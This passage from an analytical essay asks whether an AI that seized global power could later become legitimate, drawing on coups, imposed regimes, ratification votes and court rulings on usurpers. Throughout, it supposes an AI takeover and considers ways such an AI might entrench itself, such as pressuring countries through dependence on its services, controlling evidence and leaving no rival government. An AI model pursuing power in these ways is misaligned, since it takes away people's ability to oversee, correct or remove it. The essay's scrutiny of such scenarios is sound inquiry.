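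Countries that hold elections after a coup do not necessarily become much more democratic. An Oxford University Press (2016) blog post reports that, in countries that had coups after 1991, scores on a 21-point scale of democracy rose on average by less than one point over the following five years. Coups against dictatorships look somewhat better on a simpler measure, whether they led to democracy within two years. The share that did rose from 14 per cent between 1950 and 1989 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2015. But in both periods at least half of these coups produced a new dictatorship, and repression tended to rise when that happened.

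It is harder to say whether the coups caused the democracies, since many of these dictatorships might have fallen anyway. One test compares years soon after a coup with other years under the same dictatorship. By that method, coups since 1990 have no clear effect on democracy, although they do make a new dictatorship more likely. Comparing years within the same country instead shows a positive link between coups and democracy. Much of the difference comes from four short-lived regimes, in Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Niger, whose years in power all fell soon after a coup, leaving no other years to compare. The positive result depends too heavily on these four regimes to support general claims about good coups.

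International pressure has also proved fragile. *The Return of Military Regimes* (Powell, 2024) found that, as of late 2024, no African junta since 2021 had handed power to a civilian. *Towards Praetorian-led Electoral Authoritarianism?* (Elischer, 2026) finds that the main threat to the juntas of French-speaking Africa comes from their own armies.

Many coup leaders opened up their rule in the 1990s, but they needed money from abroad and soldiers who would follow them. An AI that governed the whole world would have no foreign donors and might not need soldiers, so their example gives little reason to hope that it would do the same. Nobody could force it to hold free elections, though it could still choose to.

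### Governments imposed from outside

In most of the world, the AI would be more like a foreign power than a general who takes over his own country. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state forced out another's leader. They found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms produced democracy only where the country already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some experience of representative government.

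The Belfer Center policy brief *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* reports that states with imposed leaders saw little democratic gain on average compared with similar states, even when the intervening power was a democracy. It notes that rulers installed by outsiders often lack supporters at home and so fear free elections. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous successes, but both were already industrialised and had little ethnic division. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, the Allies restored democracies that German occupation had interrupted. Those cases show that people may welcome back an earlier government, which is nearly the opposite of accepting a new one.

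Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, praises Monten and Downes's research but questions which cases it counts. Their full data set has 107 cases since 1816, each involving the removal of a leader from a state that stays formally independent. It leaves out, for example, American pressure on allied governments in El Salvador and the Philippines, and the peace settlement that outside powers brokered in Bosnia. Some of the omitted cases went well and others badly, so Peceny thinks a broader count might lead to the same conclusion, but he says nobody can be sure.

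He also points out that efforts to build democratic institutions are associated with more democracy in the full data, but the link is much weaker when researchers compare only countries that were similar to begin with. That comparison is better because interveners may pick especially difficult countries, so their failures might reflect the choice of country more than the method.

Imposed governments often bring violence too. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, finds that over the past two centuries regime change has made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* reports that civil war followed within ten years in more than 40 per cent of cases, while NDTV's *A History Of US-Led Regime Changes And Their Disastrous Consequences* puts the share at about a third. The latest attempts are too recent to affect these figures. In January 2026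 American forces seized Venezuela's president, and Donald Trump said that the United States would "run" the country for a time, as Fortune (2026) reported. In February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Jackson (2026), in *An Unlearned Lesson*, describes the earlier record of such operations in the Middle East as sorry.

For a governing AI, the conditions would be unfavourable almost everywhere. Humanity is about as far from homogeneous as a society can be, and much of it is poor. An AI might end the poverty within thirty years, which no occupying army has had the means to do. It could probably also prevent civil wars, but if it did so because nobody could fight it, the peace would be weak evidence that people accepted its rule.

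### The failures that drop out of view

By Applbaum's count, almost every state in the United Nations has been through a revolution, a coup or an occupation, or is not very old. Counting only existing states introduces survivorship bias, which can make acceptance look like the normal result of a wrongful founding. Conquerors whom people never accept are more likely to lose power, and the count leaves out states that have disappeared.

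A fairer test starts from conquests in a given year and follows all of them. In 1940 Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and much of France, and the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states. Germany had lost all its conquests by 1945, and the Soviet Union had lost its by 1991. Somebody who looked only at England would never guess how that year's conquests turned out. (One year is still a small sample, and a world war is an unusual one. Most of the land that the Soviet Union had taken from Poland in 1939 never went back to Poland.)

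People who refuse to accept a conqueror can also disappear from the record if they die, flee or become a minority in their own country. William the Conqueror's soldiers, for example, left few rebels in northern England who could write the history of the 1070s. A later survey would mostly reach the descendants of people who accepted the conqueror or who came because of him.

Even complete data on turnout, opinion polls, marriages and the absence of revolt would show only whether people regarded a ruler as legitimate. Simmons could agree with every fact in FitzNeal's account and still deny that Henry II had a right to rule anyone who had not consented. Someone who thinks good rule is enough could say that Park had a right to rule in 1970, whatever his critics thought. Historical evidence cannot settle this disagreement. It is more useful to those who think a people's free acceptance matters,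 because it shows how hard such acceptance is to detect while the ruler is still in power.

The running case puts the vote in year 30, so it is worth asking how the five cases stood thirty years after their foundings.

| Founding | Thirty years later | Signs of acceptance by then |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1066 | William's son was king, and Normans held most of the large estates | No major English revolt for two decades |
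| Hawaii, 1893 | An American territory whose governor the US president appointed | Residents voted in local elections |
| Baltic states, 1940 | Soviet republics under one-party rule | Official turnout above 99 per cent |
| South Korea, 1961 | A democracy since 1987 | Free elections, and continuing admiration for Park |
| Portugal, 1974 | A parliamentary democracy in the European Union | Free elections, and a public holiday for the coup |

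The Baltic republics had the highest official approval but the least real acceptance. The evidence of acceptance is much better in South Korea and Portugal, because by then people could vote their governments out. If the AI's 90 per cent came from a vote that could not remove it, that result would be closer to the Baltic figure than to the other two.

Survival is also weaker evidence of acceptance for an AI government than for a human one. Human rulers need soldiers and money to hold down an unwilling population, so when their government lasts for centuries, that is some evidence that people came to accept it. An AI that people could not resist might last just as long whether or not they accepted it.

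### What a governing AI could copy

In the cases that went best, the rulers handed over power, as Portugal's officers did to an elected assembly, or crowds forced them to open it up, as happened to South Korea's generals. A governing AI could do what the Portuguese officers did if it made sure it could not take the power back. But it would lack the rivalry among founders that helped in Portugal, unless several AIs had taken power together and disagreed about what to do with it.

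The founders had also died or left power. William had been dead for about a century when FitzNeal wrote, and South Korea became a democracy eight years after Park's death. Death was not necessary in Portugal, where António Ramalho Eanes, one of the officers who rose to prominence after the coup, won two presidential elections and left office when his second term ended in 1986. Stalin's death in 1953 did not make Moscow's rule any more welcome in the Baltic states. It seems to matter more that founders stop ruling than that they die, so an AI that doesn't die could still meet this condition by stepping down.

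An AI would have a harder time merging with the people it governs. In England the conquerors married the conquered, and after 1204 most of them had no other country to go back to, so after a few generations it made little sense to ask which people ruled the other. Park and the Portuguese officers already belonged to the nations they governed, so they did not need to merge. An AI cannot marry into the population. It could employ people throughout its government, but they would still work for it, as many English clerks and sheriffs worked for William.

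If everyone took the AI's advice every day, then after a few generations people might be unable to tell their own opinions from the AI's. FitzNeal would have found no boundary between people and the AI either. But in England the boundary disappeared because the Normans changed as well, and eventually spoke English. If only the humans changed, the AI would have absorbed them, and their acceptance would be better evidence of its influence than of its right to rule.

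Estonians knew what Finland was like and had an earlier state of their own to go back to, and both helped to undo Soviet rule. Under the AI, people would have no country outside its rule to compare with their own. After thirty years, many older people would still remember their former governments, as many Estonians did in 1970, but there would be fewer of them each year. Acceptance would probably rise as these people died, even if the AI governed no better than before.

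## Votes and conventions held to ratify an irregular founding

A year after their coup, Portugal's officers let voters elect the assembly that wrote the country's new constitution. Other founders have kept power, or the constitution they wrote, and then asked people to approve it. Formal approval after the fact, by a vote or a convention, is called ratification, and the vote in year 30 would be an example. Lawyers have long had to decide when such approval counts in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

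### What agency law requires

If your assistant orders a thousand chairs in your name without asking you, the order does not bind you, but you can ratify it if you like the chairs. The American Law Institute, an association of lawyers that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, explains that the law then treats the order "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Your approval therefore takes effect from the day the assistant placed the order.

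Deborah DeMott, the lead drafter of the institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), sets out the conditions in *Ratification*. The principal, meaning the person for whom the agent acts, must know all the material facts and approve a specific act without being coerced. English law also requires the agent to have claimed to be acting for somebody. The Restatement lets a principal ratify even if the agent hid the fact that he had one, but he must have been acting for her. A burglar who takes your silver is not acting for you, so you can forgive the theft but not ratify it. Likewise, humanity could not ratify the AI's seizure of power if the AI did it to enrich its developer.

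Accepting benefits is weak evidence of approval. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. A Colorado court held that keeping the money did not clearly amount to ratification. Similarly, people do not approve the AI's takeover by eating the food it distributes, since they need to eat and had a claim to food before the takeover.

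A principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorized act normally gives up her claims against the agent. In a 1972 case (available on SCOCAL), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had ratified a man's forgeries could no longer claim damages from him. But DeMott notes that under American law, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss keeps her claims. Anyone who voted for the AI because the hospitals would lose power without it would be in that position.

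In American law, a principal can ratify an agent's act only if she existed when the agent acted, and in English law she must also have had legal capacity then. Taken literally, the American rule would stop anyone under 30 from ratifying the takeover 30 years later, and the English rule would stop anyone under 48. Those people could still approve the AI's rule from then on. A defender of the AI might answer that the principal is humanity as a whole, which existed all along, just as a country outlives its citizens. But at the time of the takeover no institution could have appointed a world ruler on humanity's behalf, so it is unclear who could ratify the appointment later.

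If the vote made the AI humanity's agent, humanity could dismiss it at any time afterward, which makes the agency analogy awkward for any ruler who relies on it. Under the sections collected in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts subject to the principal's control, and the principal may withdraw the agent's authority even if the two agreed otherwise. There are narrow exceptions, such as powers given as security for a debt.

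### A parliament with no king to call it

James II fled England in December 1688, after his son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with an army. Only a monarch could summon a parliament, but William issued writs for elections anyway, and the assembly that met in January 1689 was known as a Convention. History of Parliament's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?* (2019) reports that the Duke of Newcastle refused to take part in what he called "that assembly".

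In February the Convention declared William and Mary king and queen. A week later, according to Archontology, it passed an act making itself a parliament "notwithstanding any fault of writ or writs of summons". This was circular, because the Convention had made William king and his assent now made the Convention a parliament. In a speech printed in British History Online's *Debates in 1689*, one member defended this by arguing that subjects may meet in an emergency "when forms cannot be had". He cited the Convention of 1660, which restored Charles II, and noted that a later parliament confirmed some of that Convention's acts.

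William and Mary took the same precaution. They summoned a new parliament in the regular way, and in 1690 it passed what is now called the *Crown and Parliament Recognition Act 1689*, which declares that the Convention's acts "were and are" laws. The past tense makes the approval retroactive, as in agency law. But the approval was still circular, since the new parliament met on the orders of monarchs whom the Convention had created. Members who thought the Convention's acts void would have had to conclude that they had no right to sit in the new parliament.

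The Convention chose the question it would decide, but it did so under pressure. William's troops held London, and he made it known that he would go home if he did not get the crown. Refusing him might have brought James back or started a civil war. William could still have lost, since a plan to leave James king in name and appoint a regent failed in the House of Lords by only a few votes. The Convention's greater weakness was how few people had a say. Most men and virtually all women had no vote, and nobody asked the Irish, many of whom went on to fight for James.

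### Nine states out of thirteen

America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, allowed changes only if every state legislature agreed. In 1787 a convention in Philadelphia, which Congress had called to revise the Articles, wrote a new constitution instead. Under its final article, it would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine of the thirteen had approved it. James Madison, who helped write it, admitted in *The Federalist* that the delegates had departed from their instructions on this point. He argued that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities".

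The ratification of the US Constitution came closer than most to meeting the conditions. The text was public, newspapers argued over it for months, and its supporters could have lost. Massachusetts approved it by 187 votes to 168, and New York by 30 to 27. A state that refused would stay outside the new union, although little would remain of the old one. However, the voters were mostly white men with property, and enslaved people had no say on a constitution that protected slavery.

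Rhode Island was the last of the thirteen original states to ratify the US Constitution. *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, 2013) records that its legislature refused three times to send delegates to Philadelphia. In March 1788 the legislature put the constitution directly to the voters instead of calling a ratifying convention, and they rejected it by 2,714 to 238. Many supporters boycotted the vote, so the margin overstates the opposition, but only two of the state's thirty towns were in favour.

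By early 1790 the other twelve states had joined. Rhode Island finally called a convention, which met in March and adjourned without deciding. On 18 May the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off most of the state's trade. On 24 May a town meeting in Providence considered separating from Rhode Island along with other seaports. Five days later the convention ratified by 34 votes to 32.

Whether this was coercion depends on what Rhode Island was entitled to. The union owed no special trading terms to a state that had chosen to stay outside it. But the Senate designed the bill to change a vote, and the convention ratified by only two votes, so nobody can be confident that it would have ratified without the bill. The 1788 referendum is better evidence of what Rhode Islanders wanted, because they faced much milder consequences for refusing then. A governing AI could put far more pressure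 on a reluctant country without sending soldiers, by telling it that it was free to leave but would lose the electricity and medicine supplied by the AI's networks.

### Two Bonapartes

Napoleon Bonaparte took power by a coup in November 1799. A new constitution named him First Consul in December, and Corréard's *La France sous le Consulat* gives 24 December as the last day of the provisional government. Napoleon's government set the question for the vote on the constitution, and a majority against it would have changed nothing. He had already ruled under it for more than six weeks when the official result came out on 7 February 1800.

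In the vote of 1800, voters had to sign their names in open registers, one for acceptance and one for rejection. Officially, about three million accepted and about 1,600 rejected. The historian Malcolm Crook explains that Napoleon's brother Lucien effectively doubled the number of votes after disappointing returns came in, a fraud that historians uncovered only recently. Crook thinks the true figures show indifference more than hostility. He regards the vote of 1802, which made Napoleon consul for life, as more genuine, and attributes its higher turnout partly to victory in war and peace with the Catholic Church. Even if he is right, the later vote shows only what people thought in 1802. Far fewer had voted to accept in 1800 than the government announced, and the false total misled voters about what others thought.

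Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon needed less fraud than his uncle to win a popular vote. Voters had elected him president in 1848, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, so on 2 December 1851 he dissolved the assembly and had his opponents arrested. He then asked the French to keep him in power and let him write a new constitution along lines he had announced. He planned to use open registers, as his uncle had, but switched to a secret ballot after his advisers warned him that the pressure on voters would be too obvious.

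On 20 and 21 December about 7.5 million people voted yes and about 650,000 voted no, so 92 per cent were in favour, slightly higher than the AI's result. Louis-Napoleon said more than seven million votes had absolved him. But about a third of the country was under martial law, most opposition newspapers had disappeared, and soldiers had killed protesters and bystanders in Paris.

Many people evidently did want Louis-Napoleon. The novelist George Sand acknowledged that there had been much terror and slander, but thought the people would have voted the same way without them. She may have been right about the majority, but nobody could tell from the result, since frightened voters and enthusiastic ones cast the same ballot. He won again in 1870, with about 7.4 million votes to 1.6 million, and his empire fell within four months, after he lost a battle to the Prussians.

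Louis-Napoleon had also promised to hand his mandate to a new assembly if he lost the 1851 vote, so on paper the vote could remove him. Few people can have relied on that promise, because he had just broken an oath to uphold the constitution and the army had helped him do it.

### A fair count of an incomplete question

Hawaii's statehood vote of June 1959 had none of these defects. About 94 per cent of voters, roughly 132,800 to 8,000, chose statehood. There was no terror and no serious doubt about the count. Statehood could have lost, and it did lose on the small island of Niihau, where almost everyone was Native Hawaiian.

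But Congress had set the question, which was whether Hawaii should immediately become a state. A "no" vote would have left it an American territory. Someone who wanted back the independence Hawaii had lost in the 1890s could only choose between two forms of American rule or stay home. The vote therefore can't count as approval of the annexation, which wasn't on the ballot, though independence might have lost by a wide margin too, given who lived on the islands by then.

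A governing AI could produce the same result honestly, for example by asking whether people preferred to go on as before or to have elected advisory councils, and then reporting that 94 per cent had chosen the councils.

### The same ruler, twice

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in September 1973, and the vote he held in 1980 shows how much the arrangements of a vote matter. He asked Chileans to approve a constitution that would keep him in office for at least another eight years, but rejecting it would have left the same junta in charge. There were no electoral rolls, political parties were illegal, and blank ballots counted as yes. His government ran the count and announced 67 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against.

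The constitution also required a second vote, on whether to accept the junta's nominee for the next eight years. The junta chose Pinochet. This time a "no" meant an open presidential election a year later. The vote used proper electoral rolls, the opposition had fifteen minutes of television each night, and its volunteers collected results from polling stations and added them up independently. On 5 October 1988 about 56 per cent voted no.

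Pinochet's government was slow to release results that night. The head of the air force, who belonged to the junta, told reporters that the "no" side had won. According to the air force head, Pinochet then asked the other commanders for emergency powers and they refused. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990 but kept command of the army for eight more years.

Pinochet obeyed the second vote because other people could count the ballots and armed commanders, including the air force chief, would not help him ignore the result. His character does not explain it, since he was the same man in both years. An AI that controlled every army would not need such commanders' help to ignore a vote.

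Chile also shows why failure to replace a constitution shouldn't be taken as approval of its origin. The 1980 constitution outlived Pinochet, with many amendments. In 2020, 78 per cent of voters voted for a new one, but voters rejected the two drafts put to them in 2022 and 2023. This hardly meant they had decided the 1980 vote was fair. People might likewise vote against every proposed alternative to the AI without approving of how it took power.

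### Who are the people?

Even a free vote on a fair question needs a rule about who may vote, and somebody has to choose it. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". If an earlier vote settles who may vote, the same problem arises for that vote, and so on without end. Applbaum makes the same point about founding procedures.

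The choice of who votes and how the votes are counted can decide the result. Had the Americans held one national referendum in 1788, Rhode Island's 2,714 opponents would have been a small part of a much larger total. Because the votes were counted by state, they could hold out for two years. In Hawaii, a vote among the citizens of the overthrown kingdom and their descendants might have gone differently from a vote among all American citizens living there.

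Even if nine-tenths of voters worldwide said yes, the tenth who voted no could include a majority in dozens of small countries. Someone would also have to decide whether those countries must accept the global result, how old voters must be, and whether people who lived through the takeover should have a separate say. If the AI makes these decisions, it has chosen the people who are supposed to judge it.

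No procedure removes the regress completely, but counting the votes in several ways would reduce its importance. If the AI won worldwide, in every country, and among those who were adults in year 0, disputes about the correct electorate would matter much less. It would also help to use rules that the AI did not make. Each country it overthrew could decide for itself under its old constitution, with a "no" binding the AI there. Those rules are far from neutral, because some of the countries were dictatorships and many had borders drawn by earlier conquerors, but they do predate the AI's rule.

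This would mean that a 90 per cent worldwide vote in the AI's favour gave it no right to rule a country that refused. The American founders accepted in principle that ratification did not bind a state that refused, but they then pressured Rhode Island to ratify.

### A vote that could count

In the running case, an adequate vote would take years to prepare. Li has already argued that the AI could not run it. Delegates from each country could do so instead, on rolls and with counting methods that people could check without the AI's help. The AI would have to open its records of the takeover, including anything it did to prevent rivals from emerging. The Restatement requires something similar of an agent who wants his principal to excuse disloyalty, since he must disclose every material fact he knows and deal fairly with her. (Whether people's opinions would still be their own after thirty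 years is a further difficulty, which disclosure alone might not cure.)

The ballot would need more than one alternative to the AI's rule. Voters might choose between keeping the AI as their government, keeping it to run services under governments of their own, and having it withdraw. They could rank these options, so that opponents of the AI's rule would not lose merely because they disagreed about what should replace it.

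A separate ballot question could cover what to do about the founders. DeMott notes that in French and Belgian law, a principal can ratify an act while expressly reserving her claims against the agent. Voters could likewise accept the AI's government and still have the executives who ordered the takeover prosecuted.

People would also have to be able to survive a "no" vote. The AI would need to have trained people to take over from it, as a caretaker should, and tested the handover in a few regions. Without this preparation, people would vote yes mostly to avoid disaster. That would be sensible, but it would be weak evidence that they accepted the AI's right to rule.

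The hardest condition to verify is that the AI would obey a "no" vote. It can promise to, as Louis-Napoleon did, but when 90 per cent vote yes, an AI that would have stepped down after losing behaves the same as one that would have cancelled the result. It would be some evidence if the AI held smaller votes first and obeyed the ones it lost, for example by giving up a province that voted for independence. But an AI determined to keep power could also give up a province if doing so helped it win the vote on whether it stays in power.

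A vote would be more convincing if the AI first lost the ability to refuse the result. It would have to hand over weapons and data centres, as Pettit's view calls for, before the vote, so that the bodies holding them could enforce a "no" as Chile's other commanders did. Those bodies would also need control for long enough to be sure that the AI could not take it back.

By polling day the AI would no longer hold power that people could not resist, so a yes vote would appoint it to govern from then on rather than approve a position it already held. Voters could also confirm the marriages, contracts and ordinary laws of the previous thirty years, much as the English parliament confirmed the Convention's acts in 1690. But they could not retroactively give the AI permission to rule in year 10, when refusing would have made no difference.

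## How courts have decided when a usurper's rule becomes lawful

Most usurpers never hold a vote that could count as consent. Judges then have to decide whether the usurper's laws bind anyone, usually because a prisoner wants to go free or a taxpayer does not want to pay. Because judges must give reasons, they have produced the most explicit tests there are. They decide whether a government is lawful, not whether it has a moral right to rule, but several came to think that they could not answer the legal question without asking whether people accepted the government.

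### Kelsen's theory

Many of these judges started from the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he asks what separates a law from a threat. A bandit can force you to hand over your cash, but his command does not bind you, because nobody authorised him to give it.

An official's order binds you because a higher rule authorises it. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen asks why hanging a man can be a lawful execution instead of a murder. It is lawful because a judge ordered it under a criminal statute, the legislature passed the statute, and the constitution gave the legislature its power. An older constitution may have authorised the present one, but eventually the chain reaches a first constitution that no law authorised. Anyone who treats that constitution as binding presupposes that people ought to behave as it prescribes. Kelsen calls this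 presupposed rule the basic norm.

Kelsen defines a revolution, including any coup, as replacing the constitution in a way that the constitution does not allow. If people by and large obey the new constitution, the basic norm changes with it. The old laws on theft or marriage may keep their wording, but their validity now comes from the new constitution. If the revolution fails, the old basic norm stands and the rebels are guilty of high treason.

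For Kelsen, effectiveness decides which constitution is valid, but it is only a condition of validity and not the reason for it, just as a man must eat to stay alive but eating is not the same as being alive. He also holds that law can have any content. On his theory, the AI's decrees might be valid law within months of the takeover, but nobody could infer from this that people had a moral duty to obey them.

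### Judges who followed him, and judges who did not

On 7 October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, annulled the constitution and declared martial law. Twenty days later the Supreme Court decided *Pakistan v Dosso*, in which men found guilty of murder by a council of elders, instead of an ordinary court, had argued that this procedure violated their constitutional rights. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir relied on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen to hold that a revolution destroys the old constitution if the change is effective, so the men no longer had those rights. General Ayub Khan forced Mirza from office the same night.

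Uganda's High Court reasoned similarly in *ex parte Matovu* (1966), after Prime Minister Milton Obote took over all powers of government. In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), which reviews most of these cases, Fiji's Court of Appeal quotes the Ugandan chief justice's finding that the government was "well established and has no rival".

Ian Smith's white minority government in Rhodesia did have a rival in Britain, from which it had declared independence in November 1965. It detained Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial, and his wife Stella challenged the detention. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for many British territories, decided her case, *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, in July 1968. Lord Reid, for the majority, accepted that many lawful governments had begun in revolutions, and he saw no reason to disagree with the results in Pakistan and Uganda.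 But Britain was still trying to regain control, and nobody could predict whether it would succeed. Lord Reid thought Smith could not already be the lawful ruler, because Britain would then be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own lawful right.

He ruled against Smith but did not quite reject effectiveness as the test, since Smith's government might still become lawful if Britain stopped trying to regain control. *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma*, a newspaper report of August 1968, describes the High Court suspending all criminal proceedings while it considered what to do. But the ruling had little effect in Rhodesia, where the judges soon recognised Smith's government as lawful.

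Pakistan's Supreme Court repudiated *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v Government of Punjab* (1972). Ayub had handed power in 1969 to another general, Yahya Khan, in breach of the constitution Ayub had introduced. Asma Jilani's father was detained under Yahya's martial law. The court called Yahya a usurper and held that Munir had misapplied Kelsen and wrongly treated a disputed theory as settled law.

The second criticism matters more for the AI. Kelsen was explaining what lawyers presuppose once a new order is in place. Munir treated this explanation as an instruction to judges, when judges could still affect the outcome. A court that declares a three-week-old regime lawful gives officials and soldiers a reason to obey it, and so helps create the effectiveness that the court claims to have found.

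But by April 1972 Yahya had lost a war and fallen from power. In 1977, when another general, Zia-ul-Haq, was in control, the same court upheld his martial law on a different ground, necessity. Zia had promised elections within 90 days but stayed in power for eleven years.

### Obedience and support

Later courts asked why people obeyed a usurper. In *Vallabhaji v Controller of Taxes*, a 1981 case from the Seychelles, a taxpayer argued he owed nothing under the decrees of a government that had taken power in a coup four years earlier. The judges upheld the tax because the people had accepted the government. They also held that this acceptance made the government's decrees valid from the start, including those issued before anyone could be sure of public support.

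If a court treated the AI the same way, acceptance in year 30 would also make its decrees from year 1 lawful. Someone jailed in year 3 for breaking one could not claim compensation for unlawful imprisonment. This legal fiction may help settle old disputes, but it would not mean that people had accepted the AI in year 1.

The strictest test comes from Grenada. Maurice Bishop took power there in a 1979 coup and suspended the constitution. In October 1983 members of his own movement killed him, and American and Caribbean forces invaded six days later. Those tried for his murder argued that the court had no jurisdiction because Bishop's government had set it up unconstitutionally.

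In *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1985), the president of Grenada's Court of Appeal, Haynes, set four conditions that a revolutionary government must meet before a court may call it lawful:

1. It is firmly established, with no rival government.
2. People by and large obey it.
3. They obey because they accept and support it, and not merely out of submission to coercion or fear of force.
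4. It does not appear to be "oppressive and undemocratic".

Haynes added the last two conditions because a government can meet the first two by force alone, and he did not want ambitious officers to think that holding power for a few years would make them lawful. He said that support could come later, and that a real majority in an election or referendum would be enough to show it. But a court had to infer support from particular facts, not from somebody's opinion that the regime was popular. He found the proof insufficient for Bishop's government, though one of the other two judges thought the government had become lawful.

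In Lesotho, Chief Justice Cullinan went back to the first two conditions. In *Mokotso v King Moshoeshoe II*, he put the burden of proof on the new government but held that even unwilling acquiescence would eventually be enough, though the habit of obedience might take longer to become evident. On this test the AI would probably have become lawful long before the vote. Cullinan applied the test to the government that had come to power in 1986. Two years after his ruling, the army overthrew that government, and Lesotho's courts held that its successor was lawful as well.

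Ackermann, a judge in that later case, complained that Haynes's extra conditions did not fit "the facts of history". He was right that many governments that everyone treats as lawful began without popular support, and that some were oppressive for generations. But many gained that support later, as the Normans did, and Haynes allows for this.

### How the Fijian court weighed the evidence

In May 2000 an armed group led by George Speight stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister hostage. The military commander, Frank Bainimarama, took control, declared the 1997 constitution abolished, and later handed power to an interim civilian government. *Landmark and Limitations* (Dziedzic, 2019) describes Chandrika Prasad as a farmer forced from his home after the coup. He asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force. He won, and the interim government appealed.

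The Court of Appeal of Fiji agreed with Haynes that obedience must come from support. It dropped his fourth condition because it held that oppression affects whether a regime is legitimate, not whether it is legal. It was stricter in other respects, requiring the government to prove its case to a high standard and holding that a rival government did not need an army to count as a rival. The elected politicians were willing to return to office and claimed the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house, which counted against the new rulers. The court also treated time in power and elections as relevant, and judged the position as it stood at the hearing.

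The interim government's evidence came almost entirely from officials. They said the administration was working normally, and Bainimarama swore that most people accepted the new government. The judges gave his statement little weight because it was only his belief. They were also unimpressed that tax and land offices had stayed open, because those offices needed no instructions from ministers and most people would have noticed little difference in their daily lives.

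Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of sworn statements from trade unions, religious bodies, women's groups and others. Some described what happened to people who tried to object. Officials cancelled the permit for a peace rally two days before it was due. Civil servants could not wear blue in support of a return to parliamentary government. Police questioned one man for two and a half hours because he had asked people to stay at home for a day in protest. Given this evidence, the judges thought that people's silence proved very little about their consent. They also counted the wide consultation before the 1997 constitution and its unanimous passage through parliament as evidence that people had not agreed to lose it.

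On 1 March 2001 the court held that the interim government had failed to prove acquiescence and that the constitution remained in force. Bainimarama had been entitled to restore order and free the hostages, because necessity permits emergency action outside the constitution. But those powers end with the emergency and do not include abolishing the constitution.

By the same reasoning, an AI that seized power to stop a nuclear war would have to hand power back within a reasonable time once the missiles were secured.

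### Marriages, contracts and divorces

Courts have mostly upheld a usurper's everyday acts without recognising the usurper as lawful. Otherwise, marriages made under the usurper's laws could be void. After the American Civil War, the United States Supreme Court held in *Horn v Lockhart* (1873) that the Southern states' ordinary acts during the rebellion were generally valid, because people had still needed to marry, enforce contracts and settle estates.

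Lord Pearce, who dissented in the Rhodesian case, stated the rule that Fiji's court later adopted. A court may uphold the acts of people who hold power unlawfully if those acts serve the ordinary running of the state, do not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and are not intended to help the usurpation and do not directly help it. The majority in London would not apply such a principle against Britain. According to Insider Zim, a Zimbabwean news site, it held that the need for order could not override Britain's right to make laws for the territory. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*, a comment in the *McGill Law Journal*, describes one consequence. In *Adams v Adams*, a court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after the declaration of independence.

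Grenada's judges had a related problem, since the court trying the accused was itself unconstitutional. They upheld it temporarily as a matter of necessity. McIntosh, in *Kelsen in the 'grenada court'*, quotes Haynes as saying this would last until the government took effective steps to rejoin the old court or lawfully set up another.

Under Lord Pearce's rule, thirty years of marriages and property deeds would survive a finding that the AI had never ruled lawfully, so a defender of the AI cannot argue that people must recognise its right to rule or lose them. A decree that disbanded national armies or banned rival governments would not survive. His third limit would be harder to apply to the electricity grid, which is an ordinary public service but also helps to keep the AI in power by making people dependent on it. The grid would probably pass, because the limit excludes only acts that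 "directly" help a usurper.

### The tests applied to the AI

| Condition | Whose test | The AI in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It is firmly established | Both | Met |
| It has no rival government | Both, though in Fiji a peaceful rival counts | Fails wherever an overthrown government still offers to return |
| People obey | Both | Met, but daily routine proves little |
| They obey from support, not fear | Both | Depends on how free the vote was |
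| It is not oppressive and undemocratic | Grenada | Not oppressive, but undemocratic |
| It proves its case to a high standard | Fiji | Difficult if the AI controls the evidence |
| Its time in power makes acceptance likelier | Fiji; less certain in Grenada | Favours the AI |
| Elections show support | Both | One vote, but no elected representatives |
| The court judges the position at the hearing | Fiji | Favours the AI, since the vote counts |

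These tests apply to one country at a time, so the rival-government condition could give different answers in different places. If Norway's former ministers were alive and willing to serve, the AI's rule might be unlawful in Norway but lawful in a neighboring country. The AI could strengthen its legal position by making sure that nobody was left who was willing to govern, so the condition gives it the same bad motive that Copp's theory does.

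Whether the AI must be democratic depends on how we read the "and" in Haynes's test. If he meant that a regime fails only when it is both oppressive and undemocratic, an AI that rules kindly passes even without elections. If either fault is enough, thirty years without an election count heavily against it.

The 90 per cent vote is the AI's best evidence, since Haynes would accept a majority in a referendum. A court following Fiji's example would ask what happened to people who campaigned for a "no". An AI that allowed rallies and hostile broadcasts would do much better than Fiji's interim government did, but it could safely allow them because no rally could threaten it. Many voters might also say yes only because refusing seemed pointless, without either fearing the AI or supporting it. Haynes comes closest to describing these voters when he mentions weakness, alongside force and fear, as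 a reason people submit. He did not need to say whether people could support a ruler they had no means of removing, since every government in these cases could fall and most did.

### Who would hear the case

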